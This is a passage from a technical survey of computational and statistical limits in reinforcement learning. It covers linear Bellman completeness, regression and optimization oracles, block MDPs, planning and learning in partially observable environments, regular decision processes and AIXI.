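In *Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions*, Golowich and Moitra (2024) designed bonuses that become linear after a step of value iteration. Their algorithm needs (HdA/ε)^O(A) samples and operations, which is polynomial for any fixed number of actions A. If the exponent were exactly A, the bound with H = d = 10 and ε = 0.1 would be 4 million for two actions and 10^40 for ten.

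Another approach allows any number of actions but requires deterministic transitions. The algorithm in *Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics* (Wu, Sekhari and colleagues, 2024) explores by adding random noise to its estimated weights, but only in directions that the data don't yet cover. An episode that leaves the covered directions adds at least one new direction, which can happen at most d times for each step of the episode. The main term of the regret bound is d²H^(3/2)√T over T episodes. With d = H = 10, this term, averaged per episode, falls to 10% of the largest possible reward after 10 million episodes, the same number as for LSVI-UCB.

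Wu and colleagues still needed a subroutine that optimises over the features of all states and actions at once. Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo (2026) removed this requirement in *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions*. Their algorithm works through the episode one step at a time and collects policies that together reach all the relevant feature directions. It then estimates the rewards and uses them to plan. The only optimisation it assumes is finding the best action in a given state, which is easy when there are few actions.

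Adding a feature can break linear Bellman completeness, a practical drawback that *Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026) points out. The new feature adds new linear functions, and one step of value iteration on these may produce a function that isn't linear in the features. Full q^π-realizability doesn't have this problem, since values that are linear in the original features are still linear after more are added.

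Weisz (2023), in *Online RL in Linearly $q^\pi$-Realizable MDPs*, showed that polynomially many samples are enough under full $q^\pi$-realizability, but the algorithm isn't computationally efficient. For deterministic transitions, Ke and colleagues gave the first efficient algorithm that learns from ordinary episodes. Learning this way is difficult because the reward after an action depends on what the agent does next, so old data become misleading when the policy changes. With a simulator, the agent could return to the same state and collect new data, but without one, an agent with random starting states may never see that state again. Ke and colleagues' algorithm therefore stops changing its policy in states it has explored well. From each episode, it records only the reward that follows the last unfamiliar action. The policy no longer changes in any of the later states, so the record stays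 valid.

The table shows what is known about learning from episodes.

| What is linear in the features | Transitions | Polynomial-time algorithm? |
|---|---|---|
| Q* and V* | deterministic | no, unless NP = RP |
| values of the policies in a given set | deterministic | no, unless P = NP |
| values of all policies | deterministic | yes |
| values of all policies | random | unknown |
| one step of value iteration on any linear function | deterministic | yes |
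| the same | random, few actions | yes |
| the same | random, many actions | unknown |
| transitions and rewards | random | yes |

### How to read a hardness theorem

A theorem of this kind shows that every fast algorithm fails in at least one environment in a given class. Any class that contains the given one is therefore hard too. For example, environments with linear Q* and V* all have low Bellman rank, so no fast algorithm can replace Olive in general, unless NP = RP.

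Smaller classes of environments may be easy, as the case of deterministic rewards shows. In 2020, Simon Du and colleagues also found a polynomial-time algorithm for environments with linear Q*, deterministic transitions and a fixed starting state, provided the best action is always better than the others by a clear margin. The environments built from formulas have tiny margins. With 10 variables and r = 8, an episode can last 100 million steps, and a wrong flip at the start lowers the chance of a reward by less than two in ten million. Learning may be much easier in environments where mistakes noticeably lower the expected reward.

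None of these results shows that typical environments are hard. Showing that would require a probability distribution over environments and a proof that fast algorithms fail on most environments drawn from it. NP ≠ RP doesn't imply such a failure, since it concerns only the hardest formulas. Cryptographic assumptions do concern randomly drawn problems, and theorists use them to prove that some other learning problems are hard.

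The assumptions are unproven and differ in strength. rETH implies NP ≠ RP, which implies P ≠ NP. An algorithm that solved 3-SAT in time 2^√v would refute rETH, which the exponential lower bounds rely on, but it would not affect the 2022 theorem.

The difficulty of the computation also depends on which functions the agent fits to its data. Steier notes that regression with linear functions takes little computation, while training neural networks often works well in practice but has no worst-case guarantee.

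## Guarantees that count calls to a learning subroutine

A theorem that requires a proven running time for every step can't cover an agent that trains a neural network. Many results avoid this problem by treating the difficult step as an oracle and counting the agent's calls to it. An algorithm is oracle-efficient if it runs in polynomial time when each call counts as one step.

These are the most common oracles:

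- A regression oracle takes inputs labelled with numbers and returns a rule for predicting the labels of new inputs. The rule must be nearly as accurate as the best one in a given class.
- An optimization oracle takes past data and returns the member of a class, such as a policy, that would have done best on them.
- A planning oracle takes a complete model of an environment and returns a good policy for it.

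An offline oracle receives all its data at once, usually as independent samples from one distribution. An online oracle predicts each label before receiving it, and its guarantee must hold for every sequence of examples.

### From regression to a contextual bandit

In a contextual bandit, the agent sees some information before each choice, as a doctor sees a patient's record before choosing a treatment. It then learns the reward of the chosen action only. Foster and Rakhlin (2020), in *Beyond UCB*, reduce this problem to online regression with an algorithm called SquareCB, which chooses actions much as E2D does in an ordinary bandit. With A actions, each round goes as follows:

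1. The oracle predicts the reward of every action in the present context.
2. The agent finds the action with the highest prediction. It gives every other action the probability 1/(A + γΔ), where Δ is how far that action's prediction falls below the highest one. The leading action gets the remaining probability.
3. The agent draws an action and observes its reward.
4. It passes the context, the action and the reward to the oracle as a new example.

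If the predictions for three treatments are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and γ is 100, the agent chooses the first treatment 90% of the time, the second 7.7% and the third 2.3%.

As with E2D, the size of the prediction errors limits the regret in each round:

$$\text{expected regret}\;\le\;\frac{2A}{\gamma}+\frac{\gamma}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{prediction error for the chosen action})^2\big].$$

Suppose the third treatment is really worth 0.8 and the other two predictions are correct. The agent loses about 0.105 per round by neglecting the best treatment. It still tries that treatment 2.3% of the time and finds a prediction error of 0.5, which makes the right side about 0.205.

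Let Est be the oracle's total squared error. If the oracle's class contains the true expected rewards, adding up the rounds and choosing the best γ gives, with probability at least 1−δ,

$$\mathrm{Regret}\;\le\;4\sqrt{AT\cdot\mathrm{Est}}+8\sqrt{AT\log(2/\delta)}.$$

For rewards that are linear in d features, a fast oracle has Est of about d·log(T/d). With 10 actions, 20 features and δ = 0.01, the bound is 24% of the largest possible reward after a million rounds and 2.8% after 100 million. Each round takes A predictions from the oracle and one update to it.

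Earlier algorithms with optimal regret used an oracle that finds the best policy for an arbitrary data set, a problem that is intractable even for simple classes of policies. Regression is often easier, but the factor √A is still a problem when there are very many actions. *Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023) gives efficient algorithms whose regret and computing time don't depend on the number of actions. These algorithms either require the actions to have a linear structure or measure regret against a weaker policy.

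### How much an optimization oracle can help

SquareCB needs an online oracle because the examples depend on the agent's earlier choices. An offline oracle can be much less useful for such problems. *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* (Hazan and Koren, 2015) shows this for a player who follows one of N experts in each round. An adversary fixes the experts' losses in advance, and the player tries to do nearly as well as the best single expert.

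The standard method keeps a weight for each of N experts. It needs only about log N rounds, but updating all the weights takes time of order N. Hazan and Koren add an oracle that finds, in a single step, the best expert for any mixture of the adversary's moves. Always following the expert that has done best so far doesn't work, because the adversary can make that expert do badly in the next round.

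Their algorithm competes with about √N randomly drawn experts, one of which is probably among the last √N to take the lead. Once that expert has led, the algorithm only has to track the few leaders that follow. The total time is of order √N, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors.

With N = 2^40, this reduces about a trillion steps to about a million. If the losses were instead independent samples from one distribution, on the order of 40 examples and one oracle call would be enough. An efficient offline oracle therefore doesn't guarantee efficient online learning unless the class has some helpful structure.

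### Block MDPs

In reinforcement learning, the agent's choices also determine which states it sees. The standard setting for studying oracles here is the block MDP, in which a few latent states produce many possible observations. Suppose the agent in the workshop sees a photograph of the machine instead of the word "Good" or "Worn". A huge number of photographs are possible, but each can come from only one of the two states.

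A decoder maps each observation to its latent state. The agent has a class Φ of possible decoders, such as all neural networks of a certain size, but doesn't know which one is right. The amount of data it needs is polynomial in the number of latent states S, the number of actions A, the horizon H and log|Φ|, and doesn't depend on the number of possible observations.

Computing is harder because a network with 1,000 16-bit weights gives 2^16,000 possible decoders. The logarithm of this number is manageable, but trying every decoder is infeasible.

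In the matching regression problem, each photograph has a label of 0 or 1, and the probability of a 1 depends only on the latent state. The learner has to predict this probability for new photographs. Reinforcement learning in block MDPs is at least as hard as this problem, because a fast agent for block MDPs could be used to solve it.

Reinforcement learning is no harder than regression in some special cases: when each episode has only one step, when the latent transitions are deterministic, or when the agent already has data that cover all the states.

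### When exploring is harder than predicting

*Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) shows that regression is not enough in general. The paper studies reward-free exploration, in which the agent must return a small set of policies that covers the environment, meaning that for each latent state, some policy in the set reaches that state about as often as any policy could.

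Their proof relies on learning parity with noise, the problem of finding a secret string of n bits from noisy samples. Each sample consists of a random string u and a bit that indicates whether u and the secret have an odd number of 1s in common. This bit is wrong with probability 1/2 − δ. Without the errors, a computer could find the secret by solving linear equations. With them, the time needed is assumed to grow faster than any polynomial in 1/δ as δ shrinks.

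A simple version of their environment has two steps and two latent states, 0 and 1. The first state b is random. The agent chooses a = 0 to keep the state or a = 1 to switch it. To reach state 0 every time, it has to work out b from the first observation, which contains

- a random string u,
- the noisy parity bit for u, flipped once more if b = 1, and
- an encrypted copy of b.

The encrypted copy ensures that each observation belongs to only one state, but it is useless to anyone who doesn't know the secret.

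In the regression problem, the learner also has a label correlated with b. Adding the label to the second part of the observation modulo 2 cancels b and leaves an ordinary parity sample with extra noise. If δ = 0.01 and the label is right 75% of the time, the parity bit is wrong 49.5% of the time.

An exploring agent has no labels, so it can cancel b only by adding the two observations from one episode, which also adds their noise. The resulting parity bit is wrong with probability 1/2 − 2δ², or 49.98%. Golowich and colleagues prove that this version of the problem is at least as hard as learning parities with that much noise. Merely checking a guess at the secret takes on the order of 40,000 samples in the regression problem and 25 million here, and the assumption implies that finding the secret can be harder by more than any fixed polynomial factor.

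This simple environment is hard only if the agent has to reach state 0 almost every time, since random actions already reach it half the time. The full proof uses longer episodes in which random actions rarely reach some states. For any polynomial in H, A, S and log|Φ|, the proof gives a family of environments where exploration takes longer than regression by at least that factor. The regression data must look like data from an environment in the family, which is reasonable because the agent would collect such data.

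### Why a regression oracle doesn't help

Suppose now that calling a regression oracle takes no computation. The agent still needs to give the oracle labels that are informative about the latent state. If one action led to Worn machines more often than another, the agent could label each photograph with the action that preceded it. Predicting these labels would help it distinguish the states.

This fails in the two-state environment because the second state is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whichever action the agent takes. Labels based on the action are therefore unrelated to the state, and the oracle's best prediction is a constant.

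Golowich and colleagues use this idea to prove a second theorem, which also covers agents that seek reward. In their hard environments, every fixed sequence of actions leads to the same distribution over latent states, and the observations are too hard to decode. An agent with a regression oracle then needs either exponential time or exponentially accurate answers from the oracle. The result assumes that pseudorandom permutations, a standard cryptographic tool, exist with very strong security.

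### An oracle that is enough

Rohatgi and Foster (2025), in *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, find that an oracle for two-context regression does help. They call the regression problem above one-context regression. In two-context regression, each example has two observations, and the probability of a label of 1 depends on both latent states.

An agent can create such labels itself. For a given action, it collects pairs of consecutive observations and labels them 1. It then replaces the second observation in some pairs with one from another episode and labels those pairs 0. In the two-state environment, with equally many real and false pairs, the correct prediction is 2/3 if the action could have led from the first state to the second and 0 if it couldn't. An oracle that predicts the labels accurately lets the agent tell which observations share a latent state.

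Their algorithm, PCE, uses this to explore one step further at a time:

1. It uses the policies found so far to collect real and false pairs, and trains the oracle on them.
2. It groups the new observations for which the oracle makes nearly the same predictions.
3. For each group, it invents a reward for reaching that group and finds a policy that earns it.

The algorithm goes through the whole episode repeatedly, because policies for rarely visited states may make further states reachable. It returns at most H²S² policies.

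Rohatgi and Foster also prove the converse, that an algorithm for reward-free exploration can solve two-context regression. For each example, they simulate a two-step episode. The agent sees the first observation, then acts by guessing a value g between 0 and 1 for the label y. It then sees the second observation with probability 1 − (g−y)² and a failure state otherwise. For instance, if it guesses 0.7 when the label is 1, it sees the second observation 91% of the time.

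To reach a given latent state as often as possible, a policy must guess well whenever the second observation comes from that state. The exploration algorithm returns such a policy for each state, and one-context regression then picks the right policy for each second observation. Two-context regression is therefore a minimal oracle, meaning it is sufficient and necessary up to polynomial factors. The proof of necessity requires two extra states that the agent can always recognise.

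### The value of resets

The restarts discussed so far return the agent to the beginning of an episode. Resets let it return to any observation it has seen and try a different action. This is possible in a video game with saved positions, but usually not for a robot in a kitchen.

Rohatgi and Foster show that one-context regression is enough if the agent has resets. The agent returns to a stored observation many times, tries different actions and labels each result with its origin. Since the first observation stays the same, the oracle needs only the second as input.

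In the two-state environment, resets let the agent return to the same first observation repeatedly. From there, keeping the state always leads to one latent state and switching it always leads to the other, so the action perfectly labels the two groups. Adding the action to the parity bit leaves an error rate of 1/2 − δ, or 49%, instead of 49.98%, so resets remove the difficulty that the simple separation relies on.

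This and the result of Golowich and colleagues together prove that resets can save computation, given the cryptographic assumption. Rohatgi and Foster say this is the first proof of such a benefit. They call one-context regression only nearly minimal in this setting because their proof that the agent needs it covers only labels without noise.

### Low-rank MDPs and fewer calls

In a low-rank MDP, as in a linear MDP, transition probabilities are linear in d features, but the agent has to learn the features. Block MDPs are a special case. Rohatgi and Foster give cryptographic evidence that the equivalent of one-context regression isn't enough for low-rank MDPs, even with resets.

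*Breaking the Computational Barrier* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger learning oracle, which can also fit a complete model of the transitions. In each iteration, the algorithm fits a model and adds an exploration bonus to the rewards. It then works backwards through the episode, estimating the value of each action under the policy it has already chosen for later steps. This requires at most H(H−1)/2 regressions per iteration (45 for H = 10) and no planning oracle.

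The number of iterations is of order H⁴d³A²·log|Θ|/ε², where Θ is the class of models. With H = d = 10, A = 4, log|Θ| = 50 and an allowed loss of 10% of the largest possible reward, the algorithm needs 8 billion iterations and 360 billion regressions, ignoring constants and other logarithmic factors. It also needs to know the rewards and needs a source of sample states that covers the states the best policy would visit.

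Huang and colleagues argue that an oracle for planning is more demanding than one for evaluating a given policy. The best method they know for planning by regression needs only H calls, but the permitted error shrinks exponentially with H. With four actions and ten steps, it contains a factor of about 10^−12. They point out that this doesn't prove planning is harder, because a better method might exist.

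Small environments can require very few calls. The algorithm of Hu and colleagues calls a planner and an offline estimation oracle about H·log log K times each in K episodes. The algorithm keeps the same random mixture of policies for a long stretch of episodes, so the data from each stretch are independent samples. The table gives the order of the number of calls for S = 20, A = 4, H = 10 and a million episodes, omitting constants and using base-2 logarithms.

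| Algorithm | Estimation calls | Planning calls |
|---|---|---|
| E2D | 1,000,000 (online) | 1,000,000 |
| Jian Qian and colleagues, 2024 | 43 | 69,000 |
| Hu and colleagues, K known | 43 | 43 |
| Hu and colleagues, K unknown | 200 | 200 |

Hu and colleagues extend the method to linear MDPs with infinitely many states. The formulas for the number of calls stay the same, but the regret grows like K^(3/4) instead of √K.

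### A pretrained model as the oracle

A pretrained language model can serve as a different kind of oracle that supplies candidate responses. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) studies agents that learn from rewards and can sample from such a model as often as they like. The number of samples an agent needs depends on the model's coverage, which is roughly how likely it is to produce a near-optimal response. If one response in C is good, the agent has to draw about C samples to find one.

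They prove that poor coverage forces every algorithm in this framework to run for a long time, even when the agent could learn from few rewards. For a simple class of policies, they also give an algorithm that needs little data and runs fast when coverage is good.

Under further assumptions, coverage of single tokens can replace coverage of whole responses. If a response has 20 tokens and the base model picks each one correctly half the time, only about one response in a million is entirely correct. An agent that could recognise each correct token and keep it before sampling the next would need only about 40 token samples.

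### Where the hard part goes

For some oracles, counting calls only moves the hard computation into the oracle. For example, Olive would become oracle-efficient if we assumed a subroutine that searches its candidates, but this would not make it any easier to run.

The objection is weaker for an oracle that is also necessary. If two-context regression is intractable for a class of decoders with the two recognisable states, so is reward-free exploration. So if a fast algorithm can explore such a class without being given the oracle, a fast oracle for that class also exists. The oracle also only has to predict well, which doesn't require identifying the right decoder. Identifying the decoder is NP-hard for many classes, but Rohatgi and Foster note that researchers consider prediction alone unlikely to be NP-hard.

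Oracles also make hardness results more informative. The NP-hardness proofs for linear values leave open whether an agent would still struggle if supervised learning were easy. The separation by Golowich and colleagues shows that exploration can be difficult even then.

The sceptic has a stronger objection to the accuracy that these guarantees assume. A neural network may predict well on held-out data from the current policy but badly on the states that a new policy reaches. The theorems can also require far more accuracy than any real oracle could provide. For two steps, two latent states and a final error of 0.1, the settings in PCE's proof require a regression error below 10^−120.

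## Environments whose state is partly hidden

In a block MDP, the right decoder can identify the latent state from a single observation, but in many environments one observation doesn't contain enough information. For example, a doctor's measurements don't fully determine a patient's condition, and a card player can't see the other hands. The agent then has to infer the state as well as it can from all its actions and observations so far.

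### Beliefs

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP whose state the agent doesn't see. After each action it receives an observation o, which has probability O(o|s) if the hidden state is s. The agent's belief b gives the probability of each state, given the history. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(s')=\frac{O(o|s')\sum_s P(s'|s,a)\,b(s)}{\sum_{x}O(o|x)\sum_s P(x|s,a)\,b(s)}.$$

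Suppose the workshop's machine is under a cover, and a sensor reports its state, "Good" or "Worn", correctly 80% of the time. The agent receives its earnings only at the end, so it can't infer the state from them along the way. The machine starts Good and the agent runs it for a day, which leaves it Good with probability 50%. If the sensor now reports "Good", that probability rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 80%. Another day of running halves it to 40%, and a report of "Worn" then lowers it to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.48), or about 14%.

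The best policy depends only on the belief and the time left. A POMDP is therefore an MDP whose states are beliefs, but there are infinitely many beliefs. A planner could list every history instead, but with two actions and two sensor readings there are about 10^18 histories after 30 days. It could also round beliefs to a grid, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of states in the POMDP.

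### Planning in a known POMDP

The clause environment is a POMDP in which the clause is hidden, so planning in POMDPs is at least NP-hard. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that it is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory and no limit on time. It contains NP, and most theorists believe it is larger.

The extra difficulty arises when the agent sets only every other variable and the environment sets the rest by coin tosses that the agent can see. Earning 1 every time then requires a strategy that makes all the clauses true however the coins fall, and deciding whether one exists is a standard PSPACE-hard problem. Unlike a satisfying setting, which is short and easy to check, a strategy may need a different reply to every sequence of tosses. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also proved that optimal policies have no polynomial-size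 description in general, unless PSPACE equals a class that theorists believe is smaller.

If no perfect strategy exists, the best policy may fail on only one combination of toss sequence and clause. With 20 tosses and 100 clauses, that combination comes up about once in 100 million episodes. In *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) point out that the 1987 result covers only planners with such exponentially small errors, but later proofs extend it to errors of constant size. With an infinite horizon and discounting, no algorithm can always decide whether some policy reaches a given value.

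More information can also make planning harder. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (Pla, Richard and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that can see in advance which states their next few actions would lead to in ordinary MDPs. Planning takes polynomial time with one step of look-ahead but is NP-hard with two or more.

### Learning an unknown POMDP

Even when planning is easy, learning can take too much data. Suppose the agent in the combination lock from the section on restarts can no longer see whether it has made a mistake. It sees only its position number until the reward arrives at the end. Each failed episode then rules out just one sequence, as in the password game, so the agent needs about 2^H episodes.

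Learning can also take too much computation even when data are plentiful. The standard example hides a parity problem in the state. In each episode, the agent sees n random bits, one at a time. The environment keeps track of whether the number of 1s so far at certain secret positions is odd or even. At the end, the agent predicts this parity, and the environment flips the correct answer with probability 10%. The agent earns a reward of 1 if its prediction matches the answer after any flip.

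An agent that knows the secret positions earns 0.9 on average, while one that doesn't can only guess and earns 0.5. The hidden state is the position, the latest bit and the running parity, so there are only about 4n states. Without the prediction, this is a hidden Markov model, which is a POMDP without actions.

With n = 100, there are about 10^30 possible secrets. Each episode provides roughly half a bit of information, so a few hundred episodes are enough to determine the secret. But computing it from that data means learning parity with noise, which theorists assume takes more than polynomial time. The hardness results for block MDPs use the same assumption.

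| Environment | Planning when it is known | Episodes needed to learn it | Computation needed to learn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses with coin tosses | PSPACE-hard | none, if the agent has the clauses | as hard as planning |
| Hidden combination lock | easy | about 2^H | exponential, because of the episodes |
| Noisy parity | easy | a few hundred for n = 100 | more than polynomial, by assumption |

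### Observations that carry enough information

In the lock and the parity problem, states with very different futures produce identical observations. Golowich and colleagues rule this out with an assumption called observability. Let Ob be the distribution of observations that belief b predicts. A POMDP is γ-observable if, at every step and for all beliefs b and b′,

$$\|Ob-Ob'\|_1\;\ge\;\gamma\,\|b-b'\|_1,$$

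where the double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. The workshop's 80% sensor has γ = 0.6. If one belief is certain of Good and the other of Worn, they differ by 2, and their predictions of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) differ by 1.2. In the hidden lock, γ is zero.

The assumption does not restrict how the state changes. That makes it practical, because a designer can often add better sensors but can rarely change how a machine wears out or how a disease develops.

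A similar condition requires the observations to be weakly revealing. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (2022) states it as

$$\min_h\,\sigma_S(O_h)\;\ge\;\alpha>0,$$

where O_h is the table of observation probabilities at step h and σ_S is its S-th largest singular value. This means that changing the mixture of states by some distance changes the observations by at least α times that distance, with ordinary Euclidean distances in place of sums of absolute differences. For the workshop's sensor, α is also 0.6.

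Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, prove that polynomially many episodes are enough to learn a near-optimal policy in weakly revealing POMDPs. Their result also covers environments with more states than observations, if several observations in a row carry enough information about the state. Their algorithm combines maximum likelihood with optimism. Among the POMDPs that explain the data nearly as well as the best one does, it picks the one whose best policy would earn the most reward. Nobody knows an efficient way to carry out this search. An earlier algorithm, from *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs* (2020), has a similar limitation because it relies on an oracle that is probably intractable.

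Golowich and colleagues show that planning remains hard when the only requirement is that any two states produce different observations. They use an example like this one. Suppose every hidden clause has two versions, and the environment switches between them at random. One version produces only symbols from one half of a list, and the other produces only symbols from the other half, with a different split for each clause. Any two states then look clearly different. But because the version is random, every clause produces each symbol equally often, so the agent learns nothing about which clause it faces.

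### Why a short memory is enough

Suppose one observer has the correct belief b, and another has just arrived and starts from the uniform belief b′. Both then watch the same actions and observations. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, can't increase when the state changes, because both beliefs go through the same transition. When an observation o arrives, the expected divergence between the updated beliefs is

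$$\mathbb{E}_o\big[\mathrm{KL}(b_o\|b'_o)\big]=\mathrm{KL}(b\|b')-\mathrm{KL}(Ob\|Ob').$$

Observability ensures that the last term is positive whenever the beliefs differ. A single surprising observation can push the beliefs further apart, but on average they converge, so the second observer doesn't need the earlier history.

This argument alone shows only that the beliefs come within ε of each other after roughly 1/(γ²ε) steps, essentially the rate that Eyal Even-Dar, Sham Kakade and Yishay Mansour reached in 2007. Planning needs such a small ε that a window of that length would be longer than the whole task. Golowich and colleagues use a different divergence to prove that the expected distance between the beliefs shrinks exponentially, so on the order of log(S/ε)/γ⁴ steps are enough.

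Their planner uses only the last L actions and observations:

1. It lists every possible window of that length.
2. For each window, it computes the belief of an observer who starts from the uniform belief and sees only that window.
3. It runs value iteration backwards over the windows, treating these beliefs as correct.

If the approximate belief is on average within ε/(2H²) of the correct one, the resulting policy loses at most ε.

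A sensor that shows the machine's true state half the time and is blank otherwise has γ = 1/2. If the task lasts 100 days, rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the allowed loss is 10 (10% of the largest possible total), then the average distance between the beliefs must be at most 10/(2 × 100²) = 0.0005. The beliefs agree from the moment the sensor shows the state, and before that they differ by at most 2. The average distance is therefore at most 2 × 2^−L, so a window of L = 12 is enough.

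Two actions and three sensor readings give 6^12, or about 2.2 billion, such windows, compared with about 10^77 complete histories. For a task of 1,000 days with the same relative loss, L rises only to 16, which gives 2.8 trillion windows.

In general, with A actions and O possible observations, the planner's running time is

$$H\,(OA)^{C\log(SH/\varepsilon)/\gamma^4}$$

for some constant C. For fixed γ this is quasi-polynomial, meaning that the exponent grows only like a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. As with many earlier bounds, the constants in the proof are enormous. For the blank-or-true sensor, the general theorem asks for a window of about 170 trillion steps in a task that lasts 100.

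Golowich and colleagues prove that the quasi-polynomial rate can't be improved much if the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), the version of rETH for algorithms without randomness, holds. They encode a formula as a POMDP that repeatedly tests the agent's setting of the variables against a hidden clause, which a sensor reveals with probability γ at each step. The agent must pass every test to earn a reward, and there are so many tests that the sensor reveals nothing in some of them. For fixed γ, a POMDP of size N can encode a formula with about (log N)² variables, so a planner much faster than N^(log N) would violate ETH.

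### Learning with a short memory

*Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) extends the result to agents that don't know the POMDP. Its algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, needs quasi-polynomially many episodes, and uses no oracle. It treats each window as the state of an ordinary MDP and estimates the transitions between windows.

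To get good estimates, the algorithm has to visit every reachable hidden state without ever seeing which state it is in. It looks for a small set of policies whose observation distributions can be combined, with bounded weights, to give the distribution of any other policy. If these policies neglected a reachable state, then by observability, a policy that often reaches it would produce a distribution that no such combination could match. The set therefore covers all the reachable states. Trying to produce every possible observation wouldn't guarantee this coverage, because one state might produce all of them.

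### Decodability

Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, replace observability with a weaker assumption. A POMDP is ρ-decodable if some method of guessing the state from a single observation is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. Every γ-observable POMDP is (γ²/9)-decodable. The largest ρ for a given POMDP can be computed efficiently by linear programming, while computing the largest γ is NP-hard.

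Their planner doesn't need beliefs to forget the past. The proof treats some of the guesses as guaranteed to be correct, each with probability ρ/2, although the planner never knows which ones. The planner keeps the last L actions, observations and guesses, together with a probability distribution over when the most recent guaranteed guess occurred. This is enough to reconstruct the belief almost exactly if

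$$L=\Big\lceil\frac{2}{\rho}\ln\frac{4H^2}{\varepsilon}\Big\rceil,$$

or L = H if that is smaller.

For the blank-or-true sensor, guessing at random when the reading is blank gives ρ = 3/4, so the 100-day task needs L = 23. This constant is far better than 170 trillion, but the planner must also round the probability distribution very finely. The bound on its number of memory states exceeds 10^140, so listing all 10^77 histories would be faster. For the 1,000-day task, the bound is roughly 10^210, far below the 10^777 possible histories.

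Dobson and colleagues credit ChatGPT with the main proof strategy for a special case, which they then generalised. The quasi-polynomial lower bound also applies to decodable POMDPs, because the POMDPs in its proof are decodable.

Learning can still be hard in a decodable environment. In the hidden lock, the agent sees its position, so it can guess whether it has already made a mistake and be right half the time. This makes the lock 1/2-decodable, but learning it takes exponentially many episodes. The noisy parity problem is 1/2-decodable for the same reason. An assumption that is sufficient for planning can therefore fail to remove either of the other two difficulties.

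### A single run without resets

All these learning results assume the environment restarts. In 2005, Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour gave algorithms that approach the best average reward in a single run if the agent can get from any state to any other, as in an MDP with finite diameter.

Their main tool is an approximate reset, a way of acting that leads to almost the same distribution over states wherever the agent starts. In the workshop, running the machine for ten days leaves it Worn with probability at least 99.9%, whatever its initial condition. The agent can then begin an experiment from a nearly known state without having seen it. Such a strategy exists in every connected POMDP, but the number of steps required for the guarantee can grow exponentially with the time the best policy needs to come close to its long-run average.

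### Memory as a finite automaton

Sometimes the hidden part of the state is a simple record of the past. For the lever that releases seeds unless the bird stepped on it last time, this record is a single bit. In a regular decision process, a finite automaton reads the history one step at a time, and the next observation and reward depend on the past only through the automaton's state. An agent that knows the automaton always knows this state, so it doesn't need to maintain beliefs about it and can plan as in an ordinary MDP.

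The difficulty is learning the automaton. In *Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* (2021), Alessandro Ronca and Giuseppe De Giacomo combine automata learning with reinforcement learning and obtain a PAC guarantee in polynomial time. *Markov Abstractions for PAC Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markov Decision Processes* (2022) extends the approach to other environments in which a finite set of states can summarise the history.

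The polynomial can't depend only on the number of automaton states, actions and steps, because the hidden lock is itself a regular decision process, whose automaton records the position and whether the agent has made a mistake. Ronca and De Giacomo's bound therefore also depends on how easily the agent can tell the automaton's states apart by what happens afterwards. Early in the lock, an agent that acts at random almost never sees a difference, because it reaches the reward only if all its remaining actions happen to be right.

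## Guarantees over all computable environments

Finite automata can't describe every environment that a computer can simulate. Suppose the agent's hypothesis class contains every environment that a program with access to random bits can simulate. This class includes the workshop, the locks and the POMDPs of the earlier sections, along with environments that never return to the same situation. According to *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), it is the largest interesting class if the universe is computable.

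### AIXI

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the Bayes-optimal agent for this class under a prior that favours simple environments. For a lifetime of m steps, its action at step t is

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_tr_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\big(r_t+\cdots+r_m\big)\sum_{q:\;U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

U is a universal machine, in effect a fixed programming language, and ℓ(q) is the length of program q in bits. Each program reads the agent's actions and prints observations and rewards. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that reproduce the history so far and continue with one particular future. The alternating sums and maxima work backwards from step m, like value iteration with whole histories in place of states.

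The weight 2^−ℓ(q) is the probability of producing q by tossing a coin for each bit. If a 100-bit program and a 110-bit program both fit the history, the shorter one counts 1,024 times as much. The formula also covers random environments. A program needs about k extra bits to reproduce k particular coin tosses, which multiplies its weight by 2^−k, the probability of those tosses.

No computer can evaluate this formula exactly, because no algorithm can determine in general which programs ever produce an output.

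### A good average, but no regret bound

By definition, AIXI has the highest expected reward under its prior. This guarantees little about its performance in any single environment, because an environment whose shortest program has 1,000 bits has a weight of only about 2^−1000 in that expectation. No agent has a sublinear regret bound over the class of all computable environments, since the class contains both two-door environments and every password game.

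AIXI can also fail where there are no traps. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that it sometimes stops exploring too early. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a simple example of how this happens to a Bayesian agent. The agent can pull a lever, which always gives a reward of 0.5, or press a button, which gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The prior probability that the button never works is 1/2, and the probability that it starts working at step i is 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)). The discount factor is 0.9.

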